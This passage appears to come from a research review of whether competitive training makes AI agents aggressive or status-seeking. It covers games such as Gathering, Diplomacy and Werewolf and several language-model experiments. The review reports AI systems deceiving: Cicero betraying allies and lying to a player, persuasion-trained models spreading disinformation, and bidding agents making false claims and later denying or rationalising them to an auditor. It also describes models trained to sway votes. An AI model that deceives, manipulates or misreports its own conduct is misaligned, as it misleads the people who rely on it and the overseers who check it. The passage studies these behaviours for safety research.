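The study appeared again in a Springer edition (Rachum and colleagues, 2025). *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) reports a similar result for two agents trained on a different task, crossing a grid without colliding. Each agent earned a reward for reaching the far side, with a small penalty for each moment it took and a large one for a collision. In one version the agents faced each other, and in another their paths crossed at right angles.

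Although the agents' starting positions were symmetrical, the one that found the reward first learned to go straight to its target, while the other learned to step aside or wait. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't say how many times they repeated the training, so it is unclear how reliably this happens. Their "aggressive" agent only takes the shortest route, and its rival yields to avoid a crash, but an observer who recorded only which agent gave way would call the first agent dominant.

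Hierarchies can also appear among agents that have nothing to compete for. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) trained agents to push a box together and traced the hierarchy among them by measuring how strongly each agent's actions depended on the state of the others. Mao and Tino's *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) produced lasting hierarchies without reinforcement learning, in a simulation where agents inherit an ability score and a built-in rule makes abler agents more likely to lead joint tasks. Stable hierarchies appeared reliably only when mutations changed the scores by large amounts. In both papers, "hierarchy" means that influence flows mostly in one direction, which requires neither threats nor a desire to lead.

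### Aggression when food is scarce

In Chicken, an agent has to choose between fighting and yielding. Real animals can often ignore a rival and look for food instead. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues gave two agents this option in a game called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a delay. It can also fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for a while after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

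The team trained agents for 40 million steps while varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed a rival. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or the rival was removed for longer. If apples grew back faster than an agent could collect them, even agents that gave great weight to future rewards did not learn to attack.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired at rivals more often, because removing a rival takes time and brings apples only later. Agents with larger networks also became more aggressive, and Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. Training on a larger store of past experience made agents less aggressive, because it improved their dodging more than their aim.

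The effect of network size reversed in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase prey and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, so wolves with larger networks cooperated more. Greater capacity therefore helps agents learn whichever profitable behaviour is more complicated, whether that is aggression or cooperation.

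Leibo and colleagues came close to running part of the persistence test. They took aggressive agents trained with scarce apples and peaceful ones trained with plentiful apples, and matched them against each other at different levels of abundance, so some of the aggressive agents played in games where attacking gained them little. But the researchers wanted to know what each combination of agents would earn, and they reported the scores, not how often the agents kept firing.

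Even if an agent had kept attacking when resources were plentiful, it might have been only rigid. The researchers describe the learning method as a candidate theory of how animals form habits, and they limit their conclusions to behaviour that arises by habit rather than deliberation. On that reading, the agent would resemble someone who reaches for a light switch where it used to be.

The main result was that the same algorithm produced peaceful or aggressive agents depending on how much they could gain by attacking. This counts against the view that, in competitive training, the presence of a rival is enough to make agents hostile. Researchers still use Gathering as a test. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, uses a version with about 120 apple sites to study policies that language models write as code.

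Scarcity also matters when agents can't attack each other. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied groups in which each agent repeatedly decides whether to try to use a shared resource, such as a charging point, without knowing its capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a greater variety of AI models made dangerous overload more likely, although the risk fell when agents formed "tribes". Whether sophistication helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. The harm comes from poor coordination, since agents can crowd each other out without any of them seeking control.

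### Why ordinary learners failed to form alliances

Many accounts of human status-seeking stress the value of allies. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach agents to seek allies, even in very simple games. Competition might have been expected to teach this, at least in games with three or more players, where two can combine against the third.

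In one game, three players each choose red or blue. If all three choose the same color, each gets a third of a point. Otherwise, the player who chose differently gets nothing and the other two get half a point each. Suppose one player always chooses red. The other two could both choose blue and get half a point each. But red earns each of them at least as much as blue whatever the other does, and a player that chooses blue alone gets nothing. Training led both learners to choose red unless they started out choosing blue with certainty.

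The researchers generated 1,000 symmetrical games for three players with two actions each, and checked whether one player's fixed behaviour could put the other two in a dilemma, where they would gain by cooperating but each had a reason not to. This was possible in 54% of the games. The payoffs were random, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real competitors face such dilemmas.

The team then tried a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and, on each turn, either gives one to another player or throws one away. The game ends when nobody has chips of their own colour left. Whoever then holds the most chips wins a point, and tied players split it. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets a third of a point. Two players that exchange chips with each other can get half a point each and leave the third with nothing.

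In ten training runs with different random starting points, three independent learners quickly stopped giving, and their games ended in a three-way draw. A gift helps a rival and benefits the giver only if the rival returns it. Early in training, other agents don't return gifts reliably, so each agent learns to stop giving before any exchange can begin. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another's behaviour, the copied agent learned to give because its gifts were now returned.

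Agents also formed alliances when they could sign binding contracts to exchange chips. Two agents with this ability shut out a third that lacked it, and when all three had it, they competed to sign contracts with one another. Contracts that agents could break were harder to establish. The researchers imposed a fine of 1 point for breaking one, but early in training agents broke contracts by accident and learned that signing led to fines. The researchers therefore had to force agents to make some offers until the agents had learned to keep their promises. The agents then formed alliances, though they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts.

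Gavrilets and colleagues' model of animal coalitions assumes that animals become more willing to help those with whom they have won. The agents in Gifting had no such tendency, and competition for reward did not create one. They formed alliances only after the researchers gave them a reliable partner or a way to enforce agreements. This is evidence that competitive training does not readily produce a desire for allies, although it comes from small networks in a toy game. The agents that signed contracts were tested only in Gifting, where contracts helped them win, so signing may have been only a learned strategy.

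### Broken agreements and punishment in Diplomacy

Alliances are central to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players negotiate privately before revealing their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which develops a way to detect deceptive offers, explains why lying can help a player. A group of allies must hide its plans from its target, and a player who believes a false promise may lose territory.

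Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, examined how well agents stay honest under these conditions. They started with agents that had learned Diplomacy by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, but couldn't communicate. Without training the agents further, they added rules for proposing and accepting agreements. In one version, two players could agree not to attack each other next turn, and in another they could agree on each other's exact moves. Agents that negotiated exact moves and kept to them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate.

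Honest agents were easy to exploit, however. The researchers designed a "deviator" that made agreements, assumed its partners would keep them, and then chose whatever move looked best for itself. Deviators won two or three times as often as honest agents. This shows that breaking agreements can help an agent win at Diplomacy, but not that competition taught the agents to break them, because the researchers wrote that rule themselves.

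They also designed two kinds of defence. Some agents refused to make further agreements with anyone who had broken one. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing the move that maximized their own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. For example, such an agent would prefer a move that left it with a 25% chance and the offender with 10% over one that left them with 30% and 25%. The designers built in this concern for relative payoff, and it applies only to rivals that have broken an agreement. When most players punished offenders this way, the offenders won less often than the agents that punished them.

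The researchers then let a deviator adapt. It kept its agreements until breaking one would bring a large enough immediate gain and its opponents were weak enough, and the researchers adjusted these two thresholds to help it win as often as possible against six punishers. The best settings gave these results:

| | Agreements not to attack | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
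| How much more often it won than a punisher | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it broke an agreement | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The deviator became almost completely honest, but only because dishonesty no longer gave it an advantage. It still betrayed its partners near the end of the game, when they could do little about it. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes do the same. The deviator won a high share of games after a betrayal, but the betrayals may not have caused those wins, since it waited until its opponents were weak.

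Punishment may not last if the punishers can learn too. Punishing lowers their own reward, especially when many players break agreements, so they may do better by leaving it to others or by breaking agreements themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was close to stable, but not fully. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, might help punishment last.

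Systems that play Diplomacy against people have raised the same questions. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player named Zijlstra recalled facing Diplodocus, which Meta introduced in 2022 to play a version of the game without conversation. Early in the game, Diplodocus moved into one of his home territories, which people would often treat as an act of war, and it finished in an extremely strong position. A system that had found a good opening would make this move, though human players might see it as a sign of a belligerent temperament.

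Meta's other system from that year, Cicero, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Its developers said they had trained it to be largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, citing game transcripts in which Cicero broke agreements and betrayed allies that were no longer useful. When a human player asked where it had been, it also told a lie that implied it had a girlfriend. These examples show that training a system to be honest can fail in a game that rewards deceit. But a player trying to win Diplomacy would also betray allies that were no longer useful, and Cicero had something to gain by winning throughout the transcripts.

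*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has since extended such tests to general-purpose language models. It had them play the full game and recorded how often each model broke promises across eight games. Most models' messages became more aggressive as relations between the players worsened. These models hadn't trained by competing at Diplomacy, so their behaviour can't show what such training would do. To find out, researchers could train a model to win at Diplomacy, then test whether it breaks promises on a shared task where doing so gains it nothing.

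## Experiments and models in which the reward itself is selected

The agents in Chicken, Gathering and Gifting learned from fixed rewards that researchers had written. In a few models and experiments, selection also acts on the reward function, which meets the most important condition for drives.

### The two loops

These systems have an inner loop, in which each agent learns, and an outer loop, in which some agents replace others:

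1. Each agent starts with its own reward function, which gives a number to each event the agent may experience.
2. The agent plays many rounds and adjusts its policy to get more of this internal reward.
3. The outer loop scores the agent on something else, such as offspring or games won. Internal reward doesn't count towards this score.
4. High-scoring agents leave copies, which take the places of low-scoring ones.
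5. The copies' reward functions differ slightly from the originals, and learning begins again.

An internal reward can spread even though the outer loop doesn't count it. Suppose that in the apple-gathering game the neighbours haven't yet learned to leave when an agent charges. An agent that charges loses half an apple and gains none, so one that learns only from apples soon stops charging. Another agent has an inborn reward of 0.6 for each charge, so it gets a net reward of 0.1 each time and keeps charging. Eventually the neighbours learn to leave, and each charge brings three apples. The outer loop selects agents only by the apples they collect, so it now favours this agent, and the inborn reward spreads.

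If fruit later became unlimited, this agent would still come out 0.1 ahead each time, so further learning would reinforce the charging.

The inborn reward succeeds here because it changes what the neighbours learn. According to *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, the biologist Harley had earlier concluded that selection would favour learning rules that find the evolutionarily stable strategy. His analysis left out effects on what neighbours learn because it treated each learner as if it faced a fixed, average environment.

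Learning and selection are fundamentally different processes, although similar equations can describe them. Learning changes one individual's behaviour, while selection changes what later individuals inherit, which can include the rewards they learn from. Biologists describe selection with the Price equation, in which a trait spreads according to how strongly it is associated with reproductive success. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* points out that the actor-critic method, a common form of reinforcement learning, follows a similar equation, in which a tendency to act grows according to how strongly the action is associated with reward.

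### An inborn reward for aggression

Olof Leimar's 2021 model of social dominance combines learning within a lifetime with evolution across generations. Animals meet in pairs, and in each round an animal either acts aggressively or submits. They learn from rewards and penalties that depend on relative fighting ability, and then reproduce according to their rank. Selection acts on the inherited traits that control this learning.

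*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extended the model and listed nine evolving traits. They include how fast an animal learns, how aggressive it is before it has learned anything, how far it applies experience with one opponent to others, and how much inborn reward it gets from an aggressive act. A second paper describes the learning mechanism as the one used in previous models, so the inborn reward apparently evolved in the 2021 model too.

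An aggressive act brings a reward of *v*. If the opponent is also aggressive, they fight, and the animal incurs a penalty that is larger if it is the weaker of the two. Leaving out random variation:

- reward from a fight = *v* − *e*<sup>(opponent's ability − own ability)</sup>

With *v* = 0.9, a fight between equals yields −0.1, because the penalty is exactly 1. A fight against an opponent whose ability is 0.5 lower yields about 0.29. Reproduction depends on the rank an animal reaches and the damage it suffers on the way, not directly on these numbers.

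The second paper, Leimar and Bshary (2022), *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, reports how *v* evolved in groups of eight competitors. The simulations varied whether animals competed for reproduction within their group or across the population. When competition is within the group, the group produces a fixed number of young, so if one animal has fewer, its group-mates can have more. When competition is across the population, a group whose members damage each other produces fewer young. In some simulations, fighting also reduced an animal's ability as a parent.

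| Where animals compete | *v* if fighting does not harm parenting | *v* if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Across the population | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Half and half | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Within the group | 0.95 | 0.94 |

When *v* is 0.57, a fight is rewarding only against an opponent whose ability is at least 0.56 lower, a gap slightly larger than one standard deviation. When *v* is 0.95, a gap of 0.05 is enough. The population with the highest value fought about ten times as much as the one with the lowest.

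Dominant animals could also interfere with subordinates' reproduction, though this lowered their own fitness. The trait that controls this interference stayed near zero (0.02) when animals competed across the population, but rose to almost 7 when they competed within their group, where success depends on payoff relative to groupmates.

The animals also inherited a tendency to be aggressive. Before any learning, an animal would act aggressively in more than 98% of rounds against an opponent that seemed its equal. Hierarchies formed as the losers learned to submit. When Leimar and Bshary removed every penalty for fighting, no hierarchy formed, because no animal gave up.

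The model is built so that animals need some reward for aggression, which limits what can be concluded from the positive values of *v*. The benefits of rank arrive only at breeding time, after the contests are over, so an animal has to learn from *v* and the penalties alone. If *v* were zero, fighting would bring only penalties, and the animals would learn to submit. The model does not show that selection would prefer this reward to another, such as a reward for winning. Its more informative result is that the strength of the reward depends on whom the animals are competing with.

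The reward is also attached to an act rather than a rank, but it affects how animals treat strangers as well as familiar opponents. In simulated experiments, Leimar and Bshary matched each surviving animal with a stranger of equal ability. Animals that had ranked high in their old group were more likely to win, and they suffered the most damage because they were prepared to fight hard. Animals that had ranked low gave up readily, especially where most reproduction didn't depend on rank. This resembles the first step of the persistence test, in which developers introduce unfamiliar rivals, but not the second, because the animals had no information that rank had stopped mattering.

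### What the capture-the-flag agents came to value

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied the two loops to a video game. Two teams of two players try to carry each other's flags back to their own bases. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

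Winning is a poor reward for learning this game because each player takes 4,500 steps before getting a single result. The agents also discounted rewards by 1% for each step of delay. At 15 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counted for 22% of its value, and one a minute away for about 0.01%. An agent trained against itself with only the final result as its reward learned nothing.

The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent, or the other team capturing a flag. The two loops had different objectives:

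- inner loop: adjust the policy to maximise the expected value of Σ<sub>*t*</sub> 0.99<sup>*t*</sup> *w*(*ρ*<sub>*t*</sub>)
- outer loop: adjust *w* to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins

Here *ρ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the event at step *t*, and *w* is the table that gives the internal reward for each event.

Thirty agents trained in parallel, usually in games with others of similar skill. Periodically, a program picked two agents and used their ratings to estimate how often a team of copies of one would beat a team of copies of the other. A 70% threshold on this estimate determined whether the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, internal rewards and learning settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

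The agents' internal reward for picking up the opposing flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues show these changes for only three of the 13 events. Agents defended their own base more towards the end of training, which fits the larger penalty.

A growing reward for tagging opponents looks more like the beginnings of a dominance drive than anything in Chicken, where the reward never changed. But the designers chose each event's starting value, making it positive for tagging an opponent and negative for being tagged. Mutation only made a value 20% larger or smaller, so it could never turn a reward into a penalty. Selection could strengthen or weaken the reward for tagging, but did not create it. A reward for status couldn't have evolved, because the list of events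 included neither an opponent backing away nor an agent's standing in the population.

The agents also differ from animals in what they inherit. A young animal in Leimar's model inherits a reward and has to learn whom to fight, whereas a capture-the-flag agent inherits both the reward and the learned policy of a stronger agent. If it tags opponents constantly, the cause may be its reward or a copied habit, and results from the game can't separate the two.

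### Which groups produced cooperation

In capture the flag, one team's win is the other's loss, so the game can't show whether selection would favour more generous rewards when rivals can gain from cooperating. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied this in two mixed-motive games for five players. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when a nearby water supply becomes too dirty, but an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it and earns nothing for doing so. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and don't grow back once a patch is bare. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

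An agent's total reward had two parts:

- total reward = own points from the game + *u*(recent points of all five players)

The function *u* was a very small neural network whose weights evolved. It could reward or penalize an agent for other players' success. The outer loop selected what to copy based only on points from the game.

Wang and colleagues drew their players from a population of 50 and compared several arrangements:

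| Choice of group | Evolved reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No net reward in Cleanup, early depletion in Harvest |
| Random | Separate for each agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperative agents together | None | No better than random groups |
| Cooperative agents together | Separate for each agent | Very high reward in both |
| Random | One for the whole group | About as high |

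A calculation shows why random groups failed. Suppose cleaning makes an agent miss 15 apples but gives every player, including the cleaner, ten more. A lone cleaner ends up five apples worse off, while the other four each gain ten. Any internal reward that leads an agent to clean will therefore die out, even though each agent would gain 35 apples if all five cleaned.

If cooperative agents play together, an agent whose reward encourages cleaning can earn the 35 apples. But the grouping isn't enough without an evolved reward, because an agent that learns only from its own apples still does better by leaving the cleaning to others. In this example, it would gain five apples each time it stopped cleaning, whoever its partners were.

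This arrangement also needs a reliable measure of cooperation. The researchers had one because they could count how often each agent cleaned. In Harvest, they treated agents that collected less than average as cooperative. Where agents gain by joining cooperative groups, selection favours whatever raises the measure, which may not help the group. For example, an agent might clean water that is already clean.

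The shared reward avoids this problem because no agent can exploit its partners by having a more selfish reward than theirs. In each game, five different policies used a single reward function, which came from a separate population. The outer loop scored each policy by its own agent's points and each reward function by the group's total. Wang and colleagues compare the shared reward to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that adopt it do well.

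The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, an agent only needed to find other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, the two main weights had opposite signs, which the researchers interpret as a more complicated preference that may have helped stop others from taking too many apples. Agents in Harvest also fined each other more when each had its own reward function than when they shared one based on recent points. A fine takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that imposes it, so frequent fines can destroy most of what a group earns.

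### Competition that does not favour selfish rewards

Wang and colleagues' experiments and Leimar and Bshary's simulations suggest that how an outer loop compares agents can matter more than whether the agents compete. A developer who wanted to evolve rewards without favouring selfish ones could score each reward function by the total earned by all the agents that used it. If agents need separate reward functions, the developer could at least avoid replacing an agent just because another member of its group did better, since such replacements make it worthwhile to hold others back.

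Population-based training can create this problem unintentionally, because it has a fixed number of places. If all the agents play one another, the whole population is like one of Leimar and Bshary's groups with a fixed number of young. As in Schaffer's model, the advantage of harming an opponent shrinks as the population grows.

Discouraging aggression directly may be less effective. In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, adding a harmful effect of fighting on parenting reduced the inborn reward for aggression from 0.82 to 0.57 when competition was across the population, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when it was within the group. Artificial agents are only loosely comparable, but the result suggests that penalties for attacking a rival might have little effect on evolved rewards as long as agents still survived by defeating that rival.

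Scoring by group has its own risk, because a shared reward could encourage loyalty to teammates and hostility to everyone else. In capture the flag, the outer loop favoured agents whose teams won, and the reward for tagging opponents grew. Wang and colleagues' groups avoided this because they never played against each other. Each group's score depended on how well it managed its own apples and water, so no group could harm another.

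These suggestions come from small simulated worlds in which the researchers knew exactly what each player earned. Wang and colleagues also gave the agents this information, which they acknowledge real systems usually wouldn't have. They propose testing what happens when agents see only imperfect signs of each other's success, or can deceive each other. An agent that found others' success rewarding might then be easy to exploit, since a rival could benefit by pretending to do well.

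### Whether an evolved reward would carry over

An evolved reward could outlast its usefulness in a new setting only if something there still triggers it. The capture-the-flag agents' rewards are tied to 13 events in one game, so they would have no effect in a game without flags or tagging, however strong they had become.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested their agents on a version of the game in which two teammates collected flags with no opponents. The agents averaged 37 flags a match, compared with 44 for agents that had trained on this version. The difference might reflect time spent guarding a base that nobody could attack, or just less efficient routes. The researchers were testing navigation and teamwork, so they reported how many flags the agents collected but not how much they still guarded. With nobody to tag, the test also couldn't show whether the agents would keep tagging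 when it no longer helped them win.

Wang and colleagues' evolved rewards are more general, because they depend on how well other players are doing, which can be measured in any game with points. Such a reward could also amount to a concern for status. If other players' points counted negatively, an agent would find it rewarding to be ahead of them, even when there was plenty for everyone. This kind of reward would most likely evolve in the random groups where each agent had its own reward function. Wang and colleagues say that these individual rewards tended to become selfish, but they analyse the weights only for the shared rewards, and they measured each reward in the game where it had evolved.

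Researchers could test this by moving those agents to a game with unlimited apples and letting them keep learning. If the agents kept paying to fine each other, the researchers could then give the same reward function to an untrained agent. This agent would have no habits from earlier training, so if it also learned to fine others for no benefit, the evolved reward would be the cause.

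## Experiments that train language models through competition

The agents in Chicken and capture the flag began with untrained networks. Before a language model begins competitive training, it has already learned to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of human writing, including sales talk, campaign speeches and many stories about people who scheme to gain power or status. Competition might therefore only have to bring out behaviour that the model can already imitate, which should take far less training than building it from nothing.

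These experiments tend to measure deception and persuasion. People use both to gain rank, but also for many other purposes, so a model that learns to mislead customers hasn't necessarily learned anything about status.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. The instructions for every task included staying faithful to the source.

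For a sales pitch, training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product, with some private reasoning before each.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read both pitches while playing 20 different characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character gave its thoughts and chose which product to buy.
3. Training adjusted the first model's weights to make the more popular pitch, and the reasoning behind it, more likely. The researchers discarded the other pitch.

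This method is called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what all 20 characters had thought. El and Zou used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing. They used the same numbers of candidates and articles.

The trained models usually became more persuasive. In social media contests against its untrained version, Qwen won up to 57.5% of the audience's choices (50% would be a tie). In sales, it gained at most half a percentage point.

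GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each kind, before training and after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) or text feedback (TFB).

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
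| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harm rose in nine of ten comparisons, each covering one kind of content in one model. The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024. Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation is about five more pitches in 1,024.

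In the abstract, El and Zou pair some other figures that come from different training methods or models. They report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama after text feedback. In elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

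The exception in the table also makes it less clear that models succeed by being dishonest. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though its posts became more popular. And after rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold almost no more of them.

The "disinformation" category includes some minor errors, because GPT-4o counted any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the model's post gave 80. Rounding a death toll is careless, but much less serious than propaganda. One sales pitch invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone, which is closer to what people usually mean by deception.

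El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar attributes instead of fictional biographies. This time, seven of the 20 rates fell after training, but populist language still rose in all four cases. In most comparisons, the trained models beat their untrained versions by larger margins than before, so greater persuasiveness didn't reliably lead to more harm.

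It is also unclear how much the results depend on competition. Both pitches came from the same model, and its instructions didn't mention a rival. Training only made the model write more of what the audience preferred, so rewarding high audience ratings without a contest might produce similar results. The characters had no product description to check the pitches against, so an invented feature could only help. El and Zou suggest that real people, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrication. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing may also have its own effects, and the experiment has no comparison model trained on randomly chosen pitches.

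### Rewriting instructions between contests

An agent can also adapt to competition while its weights stay the same. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played a game in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with the profiles and counts the false ones.

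After a session, the agent reviews what happened, draws a lesson and rewrites its own instructions. It does this only once. Deleting the new instructions would return the agent to its original state, so they are more like notes than a change in its character.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, agents made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before revising them. Revision made the agents deceive more. GPT-5, for instance, went from deceiving in 64% of its turns to 78%, while its share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%. Ying and colleagues say that deception emerges in this game as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but it was already common before any revision. Testing whether it is evolutionarily stable would take a population of deceivers and a few honest newcomers, whereas here a single agent revised its instructions once.

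The researchers also guided some agents towards honesty and others towards deception as they revised. Gemini won every contract after honesty guidance, but agents guided towards honesty still deceived in about 40% of their turns. With this guidance, Gemini and Kimi K2 averaged more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore compares two styles of deception and can't show that honest bidders lose.

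Strategies learned in one bidding scenario also worked in nine others. With deception guidance, Gemini and Qwen each won all nine, while Qwen with honesty guidance won 67%, which would be six. Ying and colleagues call deception a transferable "meta-skill". But all nine scenarios were contests for a client's approval, where written advice to exaggerate one's experience would apply. Giving an agent the same advice in a task with no client would better test how far the deception spreads.

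The most unusual result came when Ying and colleagues asked agents whether they had been deceptive and compared their answers with the auditor's. After unguided or honesty-guided revision, the agents admitted every deception the auditor had found. After deception-guided revision, Gemini admitted only 67% and Qwen 70%, and some agents described their false claims as strategic necessities. The researchers call this rationalisation and, in its extreme form, self-deception.

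Competition alone didn't stop agents from admitting their deception, because the unguided agents also competed and admitted all of it. Only agents that the researchers had steered towards deceit failed to admit it. An agent instructed to refine its lies might lie again when asked about them, or it might consider exaggeration a normal part of bidding. The comparison with the auditor can't distinguish these explanations from a failure to recognise the deception.

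### Learning to read and steer a group

In hidden-role games, players have to work out who is secretly against them. In Werewolf, for example, a few players are wolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used six such games to train small language models by reinforcement learning, which changed the models' weights. One player learned while fixed models controlled the rest.

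When models were rewarded only for winning, most failed to improve reliably. In Werewolf, the share of games won reached 88% during training but ended at 38%. In Avalon, where players vote on which team to send on a mission, it rose from 23% to 39% but averaged only 25% during training. Results were best in Secret Hitler, a game of elections and hidden allegiances, where the share ended at 63%. As in capture the flag, the final result was a poor guide for training. A player can argue well and lose because its teammates vote badly, so it is hard to tell from a win or loss which of its statements helped.

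The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. The Assassin can win at the end by guessing which opponent is Merlin, so its result depends heavily on a single judgement. When trained only on wins, it improved steadily but spoke less and less, giving short signs of agreement until it was time to guess. The role that gained most from training on wins therefore became less prominent in the group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding wins will generally produce a domineering manner.

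Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded particular social skills. One model's accuracy at identifying each Avalon player's team rose from 55% to 78% with a reward for identifying hidden roles. In another task, models played a Minion, who secretly sides with the werewolf, and earned reward when other players voted for an innocent player the Minion had chosen. The rate of votes for this target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B.

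They also measured influence more directly in Avalon by having the other players vote on a proposed team, read the trained model's message and vote again. Five models all got better at shifting the vote in the direction they were rewarded for. Some of the change between the two votes could be random variation in how the other models voted, but the steady improvement during training suggests that the messages were having more effect.

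Finally, the researchers combined these rewards and trained a whole side together. The good side's win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Against nine opponent models, including several it hadn't trained against, it won between 72% and 96% of games. This version didn't reward winning itself, but it did reward intermediate successes that come close to winning, such as expelling a wolf.

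Zhang and colleagues label one curve in their results a placeholder until a stable run is complete. They say that invited human participants rated the finished games, but they also recheck their results without games involving Qwen3.7-Plus because of "overlap" with the evaluator. This suggests that a model may have supplied some of the ratings.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest of these to rewarding a model for power over others, because the reward for influence grows as other players do what the model wants. They warn that careless rewards could teach an agent to dominate discussions or hide its uncertainty, but they tested the trained models only inside the games. The models faced unfamiliar opponents, which is part of what a persistence test requires, but influence was still useful in every game.

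### Competition that improved reasoning and safety

Other researchers use competition because it makes models more useful. SPIRAL has a language model play itself at noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended SPIRAL in *GAMESMITH* by having a language model write 26 more zero-sum games, with checks that each game worked as intended. They trained small models to copy a larger model's play and reasoning, then let them improve through self-play.

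Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after copying, and to 64.9% after self-play. Its mathematics scores improved even though the games contained no mathematics problems, so what a model learns from a contest can evidently be useful well outside it.

Li and colleagues also trained another copy on the same larger model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. It scored 60.8%, nearly as much as the 62.5% from games. With a fourth model, Mistral-Nemo, the ordinary problems did better than games by 5.8 percentage points. Across the four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Most of the large improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, and comparing only the first and last scores would have wrongly attributed it to competition.

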